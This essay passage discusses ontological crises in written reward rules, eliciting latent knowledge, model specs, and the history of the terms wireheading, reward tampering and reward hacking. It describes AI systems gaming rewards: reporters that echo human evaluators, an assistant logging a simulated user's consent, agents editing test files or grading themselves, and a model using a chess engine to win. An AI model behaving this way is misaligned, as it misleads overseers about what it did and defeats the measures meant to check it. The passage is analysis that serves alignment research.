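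The rule about consent is easy to apply to most users, but harder if an AI system can build a detailed simulation of a user from years of messages and ask the simulation for permission, or if a user has a working digital copy. Whoever wrote the rule probably assumed there would be only one version of each user to ask.

### The case for removal

The argument that written rewards remove the crisis has three premises:

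1. Text stays the same kind of object when developers upgrade a model.
2. Language models have learned human concepts well enough to apply them.
3. A language model can reinterpret a goal in words when its picture of the world improves, as people do.

The first premise is about the domain of the reward function, the set of things it assigns numbers to. An output reward r(x,y) assigns numbers to pairs of prompts and answers. A model that represents the world as quantum fields still receives prompts and writes answers, so the function still returns a number. Similarly, AIXI still receives rewards through its reward channel when its model of the world changes.

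Developers also rarely need one agent to keep its goal while its world model changes. They usually train a new model on more text and then on the same written rules. Because the goal is written down, nobody has to translate the first model's internal states into the second's. An agent that kept learning for years while in use would be closer to de Blanc's case.

The second premise would solve much of the diamond problem. Yudkowsky's imagined designers had to identify what represented diamonds in a world model they had not written. A language model can read a description of a factory and answer whether it makes diamonds or glass, and it can discuss whether carbon-14 should count.

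The third premise is that language models can do what Arbital calls utility rebinding, as people do with their commitments. A chemist who promised in 1850 to keep a sample at 20°C would still be bound by that promise after learning that heat is the motion of molecules. Language models' training data describes many such changes, and the models can usually identify what an old term refers to in modern science.

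### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

Matthew Barnett gives the best-known defence of something like the second premise in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He starts from an essay by Yudkowsky about a person who wishes for their mother to get out of a burning building. The wish mentions only her distance from the centre of the building, so a genie can grant it by throwing her out. Yudkowsky argued that a safe wish would have to include a great many human judgments. Barnett observes that GPT-4 generally does what people mean and gives reasonable answers to their ethical questions.

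Barnett claims that GPT-4 can state which outcomes are good in a form people can read, about as well as an average person can. This is stronger than claiming that it understands human values, since an AI that understood them might still lie about them or stay silent. On this view, developers could soon ask a model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". Such a function would come close to a utility over world states, as long as someone could describe the outcome to the model accurately.

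Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, all associated with MIRI, have replied to arguments like this by saying that they always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and that the hard part is making it care about them. Soares has written that most of the problem is "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all". Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He answers that MIRI used to describe both the understanding and the caring as hard, and he cites Soares's 2016 warning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

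Barnett's observation matters for the ontological crisis regardless of who is right about the history, because the classical problem was how to write the goal down. But training a policy on scores from a judge that can recognise consent does not guarantee that the policy will value consent. A better world model makes both the intended goal and its rivals easier to specify.

For example, suppose it takes 40 bits to pick out "the user consented" in a model's concepts and 30 bits to pick out "a grader would think the user consented". If training favours short descriptions as AIXI's weighting does, the second goal starts out about a thousand times more likely. Improving the model might shorten both descriptions by 20 bits, but the difference would still be 10 bits, so the odds would not change. Nobody knows the real numbers, or how closely neural network training follows this weighting, and the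 intended goal might have the shorter description. The example shows only that a better understanding of human values does not by itself determine which goal a model learns.

### The same text, read by different graders

The reward for a written rule can be expressed as

r(x,y) = g(rule, x, y),

where g is the judge. The rule, the prompt and the answer can all stay the same while r changes, because the developers have replaced g. De Blanc's programmers would notice that their agent had lost its goal. A new judge returns numbers in the same range as the old one, so a change in what it takes the rule to mean is easy to miss.

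Suppose a user's digital copy agrees to share the user's medical records. One version of the judge assigns a probability of 55 percent to the reading that the copy's consent is enough, and the next version assigns 45 percent. If the judge passes or fails each answer according to the more probable reading, sharing the records scores 1 under the first version and 0 under the second, so a small change in the judge's probability reverses the policy's incentive.

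Comparing the two versions on ordinary conversations would probably not reveal this. If copies appear in one conversation in 10,000, and the versions disagree about half of those cases and nothing else, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has a 61 percent chance of containing no disagreement. Twenty test cases about copies, different enough for the disagreements to be independent, would miss it only about once in a million times, but someone would have to think of copies in order to write them.

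Developers could instead keep the old judge forever. Its scores for old cases would stay the same, but it would have to judge newer models' outputs with its older understanding. For example, a judge that had never encountered a convincing simulation of a person might mistake a simulated user's agreement for the real user's.

Research on current graders gives some reason to expect them to disagree on unfamiliar cases. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier findings that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on inputs unlike that data. Adding the word "Solution" or even a colon makes some AI judges give high scores to answers of any quality, and swapping the order of two candidate answers can also inflate a score. Leading reward models can rate meaningless text above good answers.

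Much of this evidence comes from researchers who were looking for weaknesses, and Zhang and colleagues describe top-ranked reward models as reliable on ordinary inputs. The second premise could therefore still hold for everyday cases, but the evidence counts against the idea that the score depends only on what the rule and the answer mean.

Judges would agree more often if they had formed the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem gives a reason to expect this for concepts that can be worked out from any one of several separate pieces of evidence. Consent ordinarily comes close to meeting this condition. A signed form, a spoken "yes" and the absence of any later complaint usually agree, so any one of them is a good guide to whether the user consented. If the user has been copied, this evidence can conflict, because the copy may sign while the original complains. The theorem then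 doesn't guarantee that two models will have matching concepts of consent, although unusual cases like this are where a guarantee would be useful.

### The diamond in the vault

A judge may also have the right concept and still not report what the evidence inside it implies. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, analyse this problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond. The diamond sits in a vault with a camera and many devices that can stop burglars, but the devices are too complicated for people to operate. The AI works as follows:

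1. A neural network, the *predictor*, receives the first part of a video from the camera and a possible sequence of actions. It predicts the rest of the video.
2. A search procedure tries many sequences of actions.
3. The system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people, or to a model trained to predict their judgments.

Some sequences produce a perfect video by letting a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. People who see only the video will approve. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must infer that the picture will be there. In this sense, it "knows" about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report such facts.

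The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on cases simple enough for them to be confident of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce.

The **direct translator** finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the diamond and reports where the diamond is. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator can check those variables for the diamond. The **human simulator** works out what a person who saw the predicted video and the actions would believe, and reports that. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers in two cases.

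| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on the pedestal | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it after hacking the camera | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

This differs from the case where evaluators see only part of what happened, because here the system already contains the missing information and the difficulty is getting it out. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes the core of the problem as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The direct translator therefore needs a map like de Blanc's, but from the AI's model to the human one.

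### Why scores cannot separate the two reporters

The training score compares the reporter's answers with people's answers. When people can tell what happened, the direct translator and the human simulator both answer correctly and get full marks, so training only on these cases produces a tie. Including cases where people cannot tell favours the human simulator, because its answers match people's labels by definition.

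If people label 10,000 cases and clever tampering fools them in 100, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches 9,900. Random labeling errors would not give the simulator this advantage, because neither reporter could predict them. As with Demski's bridge-building examples, more labels of the same kind would not remove the advantage.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove this as a theorem using causal influence diagrams. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the answer to which the system itself assigns the highest probability. In one of their examples, a system is trained on a human engineer's verdicts to label programs as correct or faulty. Even if every verdict in training is right, the system could learn to predict either whether a program is correct or whether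 the engineer would call it correct. These predictions differ when a program has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable system ends up reproducing the evaluator's judgments, including the mistakes. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that reproduces the evaluator's judgments. The second result assumes that the training method does not favor any system over others that perform equally well. Real training methods do favor some systems, in ways researchers understand poorly, so the result rules out a guarantee of honesty without showing that dishonesty is likely.

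Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so the problem arises even without an ontological crisis. If the assumption fails, it is unclear what an honest answer would be, because the question may refer to something that has no counterpart in the system's model.

These results limit what Barnett's observation can establish. People found GPT-4's answers reasonable on questions where they could judge the answers, but on those questions a system that reports what is good behaves the same as one that reports what people would call good. *Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al* points out that a language model may make a statement because the statement is true, because it is a probable continuation of the text, or because it scores well.

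### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues first look for better labels. A person could operate the vault, deliberately deceive the people watching, and then label what really happened. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates the best possible human observer, who would think of every trick another person could invent. The AI might still use a trick based on physics that people do not know.

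AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but explaining knowledge to people may take much more effort than training a network to acquire it through prediction. People could also label the cases using the most accurate model that a computer search can find, but that model might have no part that corresponds to a diamond or a thief. The labellers would then face an ontological crisis of their own, because they could predict the video very accurately and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

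Another option is to keep the same labels and penalise some property of the human simulator. Penalising complexity might work, since the simulator requires a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator requires only a mapping from the AI's model to human concepts. But if the AI's model is very large and unlike ours, that mapping could be more complex than the simulator.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals when it offered prizes for new ideas in early 2022. One of them uses the fact that the world usually changes gradually. A thief might raise a screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then halve the time with each new attempt. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives almost the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports the theft on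 the first nine attempts, then reports on the tenth that the diamond is safe. Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence changes the predictor's state only slightly but reverses the sentence's meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change sharply. The penalty may still work for predictors that store information differently.

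Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe any possible system on which it fails, because they want methods that will still work for AI far more capable than people. This standard is useful for finding weaknesses, but not for estimating how often real systems fail. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. They also consider it possible that language models think mostly in human concepts, and possible that some of their thinking is quite alien.

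### The rule applied to a simulated user

The consent rule can fail because the judge does not report a fact, or because the facts do not settle what the rule means. Suppose an assistant needs permission to share a user's medical records, and its log contains the line "user agreed".

| What happened | Honest answer to "Did the user consent?" | Answer of a judge that simulates human readers of the log | Remaining problem |
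|---|---|---|---|
| The user clicked "agree" | Yes | Yes | None |
| The assistant asked a simulation of the user and logged its answer as the user's | No | Yes | Getting the judge to report what it knows |
| The user's digital copy agreed, and the original has not heard about it | Depends on what "user" means | Probably yes | Deciding what the rule covers |

In the second case, most people who knew the facts would agree that the user had not consented. If the judge's internal state shows that the "yes" came from a simulation, a solution to ELK would be enough to get the right score. Without that solution, the reward may favour the assistant that asks the simulation, since a simulation answers at once and the assistant can rerun it until it says yes.

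The third case is different because the judge could report every fact and still be unable to determine how to score the answer. Christiano and colleagues deliberately set such borderline cases aside and concentrate on questions with clear answers. But an honest reporter may not be enough even for those questions. *Is ELK enough?* describes cases in which the diamond's position is unambiguous and the plan contains all the information needed to find it. With some reasonable predictor designs, an honest reporter would still answer that the diamond is in the vault, wherever it really is.

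People need more than facts to settle borderline cases. Astronomers knew a great deal about Pluto in 2006, but the International Astronomical Union still had to vote on a definition of "planet", which excluded Pluto. If the purpose of the consent rule is to give people control over their own records, the original's answer should probably count and the copy's should not. If the purpose is to protect anyone who could be harmed, the copy may also have a right to refuse. Both readings keep the word "consent" and fit every ordinary case. A written goal can therefore survive a change in our picture of the world, as the third premise of the case for removal holds, but that premise does not determine which version should survive.

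*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's concepts need not match ours closely, as long as they lead to safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. This is a reasonable reply for an assistant in 2026, which is unlikely to meet a working copy of a person. A cautious default, such as asking the original user whenever the assistant was unsure whose consent it had, would cover many of the remaining cases. That default would fail if the original user had died or if the original and the copy both claimed to be the user.

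### Written constitutions as objectives

AI companies already write long documents about how their models should behave, and they have to decide who interprets them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is a set of written principles that guides the model's behaviour and is meant to make its values more transparent, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). Anthropic's January 2026 version asks Claude to resolve unclear passages by choosing the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, taking into account Anthropic's explanations and broader intentions. This leaves much of the first decision to the model. In the case of the copied user, coherence may not settle the matter, since a document could be equally coherent under either reading of consent.

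OpenAI gives more of the decision to people in particular roles. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one that it wants models to pursue autonomously. Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The Spec's preamble describes OpenAI's broader aims and should help when it is unclear how the Spec applies. OpenAI does not want to train models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society.

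A chain of command reduces the risk of an ontological crisis. A model told to maximise human benefit has to decide what counts as a human and as a benefit in every new situation, whereas a model that follows instructions can ask the person who gave them. But it still has to recognise that person. If a copy of the user logs in to the user's account and gives an order, the model must decide whether the copy is the user before it can use the chain of command.

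OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec makes interpretation more important. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Memories would help a model tell a user from a stranger, but not from a good copy of the user, which would share the user's memories.

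Developers can narrow the choice by adding worked examples to the rules, much as courts narrow a law by deciding cases. The examples help most if they cover situations in which reasonable readers would disagree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model or a reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. An example in which a user clicks "agree" would fit both readings of the consent rule, so developers would need one in which the copy agrees and the original objects to separate them.

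Even a well-chosen example affects a model only through training. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgment that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". If an AI judge scores the model's outputs during training, the model learns the judge's reading of the example, which may differ from what the example's writers meant. The writers can correct the judge if they see its verdict and understand the case, but they have no basis for a correction if they cannot tell whether the "yes" in the log came from the user or from a simulation.

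## How "wireheading" and "reward tampering" changed meaning

Researchers disagree about what to call the failures they study. A 2021 article in The Next Web described a cleaning robot that earns reward for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses, and so pours the fluid down the sink. The writer called this wireheading, and gave "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as other names for it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had used almost the same example, with bleach going down a drain, but reserved "wireheading" for agents that tamper with whatever computes their reward.

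### From the brain to the reward channel

In neuroscience, wireheading is what Olds and Milner's rats did. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, describes it as "direct reward centre stimulation of the brain". The paper extends the word to anyone who triggers a reward system directly instead of doing what normally earns the reward. Yampolskiy also uses it more loosely for people who counterfeit money, students who copy assignments or hack into a school's computer to change their grades, and companies that pay for good reviews.

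Yampolskiy's two historical examples from AI both come from Eurisko, a program that Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. One rule searched for highly rated rules and listed itself among their proposers, so it got credit for almost everything good that happened. Another time, Eurisko changed its standards to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then did nothing for the rest of the night. Yampolskiy calls both wireheading, although the first falsified the record behind the ratings and the second replaced the standard itself. Lenat solved this by moving the code that judged the rules to where Eurisko could not modify it.

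Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper on the delusion box describes a "short-circuit" that gives an agent high utility its designers did not intend, but does not use the word "wireheading". Later writers applied the word to the box but disagreed about whether it was direct or indirect wireheading. Yampolskiy calls it "indirect wireheading", because the agent changes what it sees and the reward system then responds. For Everitt and Hutter in 2016, an agent "directly wireheads" if it deludes itself to satisfy a utility function it already has, as opposed to shifting the evidence towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

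Nick Bostrom classified wireheading differently in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, wireheading is a case of "perverse instantiation", in which an AI does what its designers asked for in a way they did not foresee. If they ask it to maximise a reward signal, it may do so by manipulating the signal. On this view, wireheading is a kind of gaming, since the agent satisfies its goal as literally stated.

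### Reward hacking as the wider category

Amodei and colleagues made a similar move with a different name. They introduced reward hacking as "a generalization of the wireheading problem", covering any easy solution that scores well but defeats the purpose of the objective. They listed six ways it can arise:

- The agent sees only part of what its goal is about.
- A complicated system has bugs to exploit.
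- A learned reward function makes mistakes on unusual inputs.
- A measure stops tracking success once the agent optimises it (Goodhart's law).
- A feedback loop amplifies one part of the objective.
- The agent can reach the physical process that computes its reward.

The bleach example illustrates Goodhart's law. Only the last item is wireheading, in which an agent gives itself a high reward "by fiat", for example by tampering with the sensor that counts points in a board game. Amodei and colleagues were especially concerned about reward processes that include a person, because the agent then has a reason to coerce or harm that person.

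The list groups examples by cause, so it does not separate tampering from gaming. The Super Mario bug that lets a player run arbitrary code appears under complicated systems, although Everitt and colleagues later used it as an example of reward function tampering. A robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess appears under partly observed goals.

### Separating tampering from gaming

Researchers began to draw that distinction in 2019. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) defines wireheading as "corrupting the internal structure of the agent" to get the most reward without achieving the designer's goal. It contrasts this with specification gaming, which exploits flaws in the design of the reward function, and conjectures that every misalignment is one or the other. Bostrom's classification had treated wireheading as a case of something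 like gaming, whereas this paper puts the two in separate categories.

Their definition is also very broad. It covers an agent corrupting its reward signal, its reward function, its observations, the process that produces those observations, its beliefs, or the process that updates its beliefs. A cleaning robot that earns reward for believing a room is tidy might find that belief in its memory and edit it. This is a possible failure of Hibbard's belief-based remedy for the delusion box. Majha and colleagues demonstrated the first four kinds in AIXIjs mazes, where stepping on a blue tile changed the reward or the observations. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile.

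The formal version of the definition compares an agent's behaviour with that of an agent whose actions can affect only the outside world. Any action on anything else counts as wireheading, regardless of what the agent wants. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that this could include an agent that repairs a mistake in its own reward function, and that their definition differs from "the present meaning of the term".

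Everitt and colleagues handled the problem by using a new term, "reward tampering". In the 2021 version of their paper, they define it as "inappropriate agent influence on the reward process itself", which excludes gaming. The definition depends on the conditions the designers relied on, so an agent that repairs its reward function as intended is not tampering. They mention "wireheading" as a name that others sometimes use for changing the reward function's code or its output.

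*Causal Machine Learning*, a survey by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), narrowed the meaning of "wireheading" again. It lists wireheading, feedback tampering and input tampering as three examples of reward tampering. It defines wireheading as an agent "rewriting the source code of its implemented reward function", and doesn't mention the output. Taken literally, this definition excludes the rats, because the lever sent a current into the brain without changing how the brain computes reward.

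*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, also from 2022, still uses the word more broadly, for any intervention by an agent in how it receives its reward, including holding a piece of paper in front of a camera. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a post on an AI safety forum, limits it to tampering with the signal that enters the learning algorithm, for example by overwriting the memory location that holds the reward. The post puts changes to the reward function in a separate category, so no case fits both its definition and the survey's.

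### What changed with language models

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking by comparing only two functions, a proxy that training optimises and a true reward. The proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The definition does not involve an agent's plans or the machinery that computes reward.

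This is a very demanding standard. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1, and proxy rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1. Both rewards rank the answers in the same order. But a model that always gives the second answer averages 0.9 on the true reward and 0.2 on the proxy, while a model that gives the first and third answers equally often averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first model to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is possible, including random mixtures like the second model's, two genuinely different reward functions always allow such a change unless one of them is constant.

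The idea also fits RLHF well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes reward hacking as getting high reward "by exploiting reward misspecification", and gives the example of language models that produce text that scores highly under their reward model but that people rate badly. This can happen without any change to the model's own machinery.

In Anthropic's 2024 experiment, Carson Denison and colleagues treated tampering as the far end of a scale that starts with flattery, which Everitt and colleagues would class as gaming. Africa and Ting likewise treat wireheading as a kind of reward hacking, in which a model manipulates "the measurement process", for example by giving itself the top grade. In ordinary reward hacking, the model leaves the measurement intact but exploits the gap between what it measures and what the designers wanted.

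In 2025 and 2026, METR and the leading laboratories mostly used "reward hacking" for both gaming and tampering. Many writers say "cheating". *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies criminological theories to reward hacking, uses all three terms in its review of earlier work. It uses "reward tampering" to describe Denison's experiment and "cheating" to describe what coding agents do when they break a rule to pass a test.

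Over about fifteen years, researchers shifted their attention from what an agent wants to what a model does. This is partly because anyone with the log can see that an agent edited a test, but finding out why takes an experiment, often with ambiguous results. The systems being studied also changed. Theorists asked whether AIXI would seize its reward channel, whereas researchers now study what a language model can influence, such as a test file or an AI grader's judgement.

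The third change is that definitions based on behaviour no longer imply the plan that made the original wireheading argument alarming. They cover habits left by training as well as planned acts.

### Five definitions applied to seven cases

The table below applies four definitions of wireheading and one of reward tampering. "Loosely" marks cases that only Yampolskiy's looser sense of "wireheading" would cover.

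| Case | Yampolskiy, 2014: wireheading | Amodei and colleagues, 2016: wireheading | Everitt and colleagues, 2021: reward tampering | Kaddour and colleagues, 2022: wireheading | Africa and Ting, 2026: wireheading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rat presses the lever | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An agent uses a delusion box | Yes, indirectly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model flatters a rater who already likes flattery | Loosely | No | No | No | No |
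| A program returns only the answers the tests expect | Loosely | No | No | No | No |
| An agent edits the test file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model gives itself the top grade | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | No | Yes |
| A model talks a user into giving praise | Yes | Arguable | Yes | No | Arguable |

The edited test file is the only case that all five definitions include. It also looks the least like the original experiment, since it involves no pleasure, no electrode and no signal inside the agent.

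The self-awarded grade is hard to classify because the designers gave the model control of its score. The model assigns itself a high reward by fiat, as Amodei and colleagues put it, but it doesn't tamper with any mechanism. For Everitt and colleagues, whether this counts as tampering depends on what the designers assumed. If they relied on the model to grade honestly, an inflated grade is tampering because it breaks that assumption. It isn't tampering if they only wanted to see what the model would do.

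When a model persuades a user, the user's opinion might be part of the measurement or part of the world. Yampolskiy lists psychological manipulation of people among the ways a machine could wirehead, and Everitt and colleagues would call it feedback tampering. Africa and Ting's definition requires an action that changes the measurement without going through the state of the world, so whether it covers persuasion depends on which of these the opinion is. The question does not arise in their paper, because the models in it grade themselves.

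Researchers also disagree about whether these distinctions are worth making. One commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* would group all forms of tampering together, because an agent that judges plans by its current values would avoid them all. Another replied that this depends on the values. If developers built an agent's values from a language model such as GPT-3, the agent might give a high rating to a plan like typing a command that will make it feel amazingly good. This is a good objection, and it also applies to Dewey's observation-utility maximisers.

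Africa and Ting argue for separating wireheading from other reward hacking because the two need different fixes. When a model exploits a poor measure, developers need a better measure, but when it manipulates the measurement, they need a system in which it cannot control its reward. This is clearly right for programming agents, since isolating the tests from the agent does not make them better tests.

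### A chess engine and the meaning of "your ability"

To call a model's behavior "cheating" is also to claim that the model broke a rule it understood. Hoang tested this claim in the November 2026 chess experiment, in which OpenAI's Astra used an engine until it read a file that defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning. A win scored 1, and a draw or loss scored 0. Astra won 19 games and drew one with the engine. It lost all five games it played after reading the definition.

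The change is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs. With 95 percent confidence, the rate of engine use was at least 86 percent under the original prompt and at most 45 percent with the definition.

Hoang next looked for the shortest wording that worked, testing 41 versions three times each and the five most promising ones ten more times. None of them prohibited the engine.

| Change to the prompt | Runs with engine use |
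|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 |
| Linked file with the full definition | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning" in place of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| Linked file: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked file: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked file: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked file: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

Hoang concludes that researchers should distinguish between failing to infer an unstated rule and knowingly breaking a stated one. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so it could reasonably have counted the tools it had as part of its ability. The scores support this reading, because using the engine earned an average of 0.95 points per game and Astra gave that up when it was given a short definition of what the test was for. A model that aimed only to maximise the stated score would have kept using the engine, although Astra may have expected a hidden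 grader to penalise it.

The original result still counts as reward gaming if the evaluators wanted to measure unaided play, because the scoring program worked correctly but its score didn't measure that. Whether Astra cheated depends on what it understood, and Hoang accepts that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the player should choose the moves. To check what Astra understood, evaluators could ask fresh copies of the model, before any game, whether the prompt allows an engine. If nearly all of them said no and Astra still used one, it would be fair to call that cheating.

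Another way is to design tasks so that a perfect score has no innocent explanation. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* describes ImpossibleBench, which gives coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass every test only by breaking a rule.

A commenter on Hoang's post objected that a system which needs such precise instructions is dangerous whether or not it means to break the rules. Hoang could try 41 wordings and see which one worked, but someone using an AI for real work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they intend. This is a strong reason not to find the result reassuring, but it doesn't show that Astra knowingly cheated, and a misunderstanding calls for a different response than a deliberate violation.

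### Whether the looser usage does harm

The case against the looser usage is that it makes evidence look stronger or more uniform than it is. Hoang found that "reward hacking" can fall from 100 to 10 percent of runs when two or three words in the prompt change. If a benchmark counts such cases together with those of agents rewriting their graders, it is hard to tell from the total how often either happens. Readers who know the older literature may also take "wireheading" to mean that a model wants its reward and has planned how to seize it, when researchers observed only an inflated grade.

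There are also good arguments for a broad term. Amodei and colleagues objected to treating each instance as one designer's mistake, because many instances have common causes that researchers can study together. Denison's experiment later supported this by linking flattery to tampering. A broad term is easier to apply, because Everitt and colleagues' distinction depends on what the designers intended, which someone reading an agent's log may not know. Whether the agent exploited the tests or edited them also makes little difference to a user who receives broken software.

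These arguments support a broad name for the field of study, but they do not justify counting all the cases together. "Reward hacking" works well as that name, provided that each study also reports what the model altered, if anything, and whether its instructions prohibited what it did. The record of a run usually contains those facts, but not the model's motives. "Wireheading" is harder to keep using, because without a definition, readers of a recent paper cannot tell whether it means altering a signal, altering a source file or wasting cleaning fluid.
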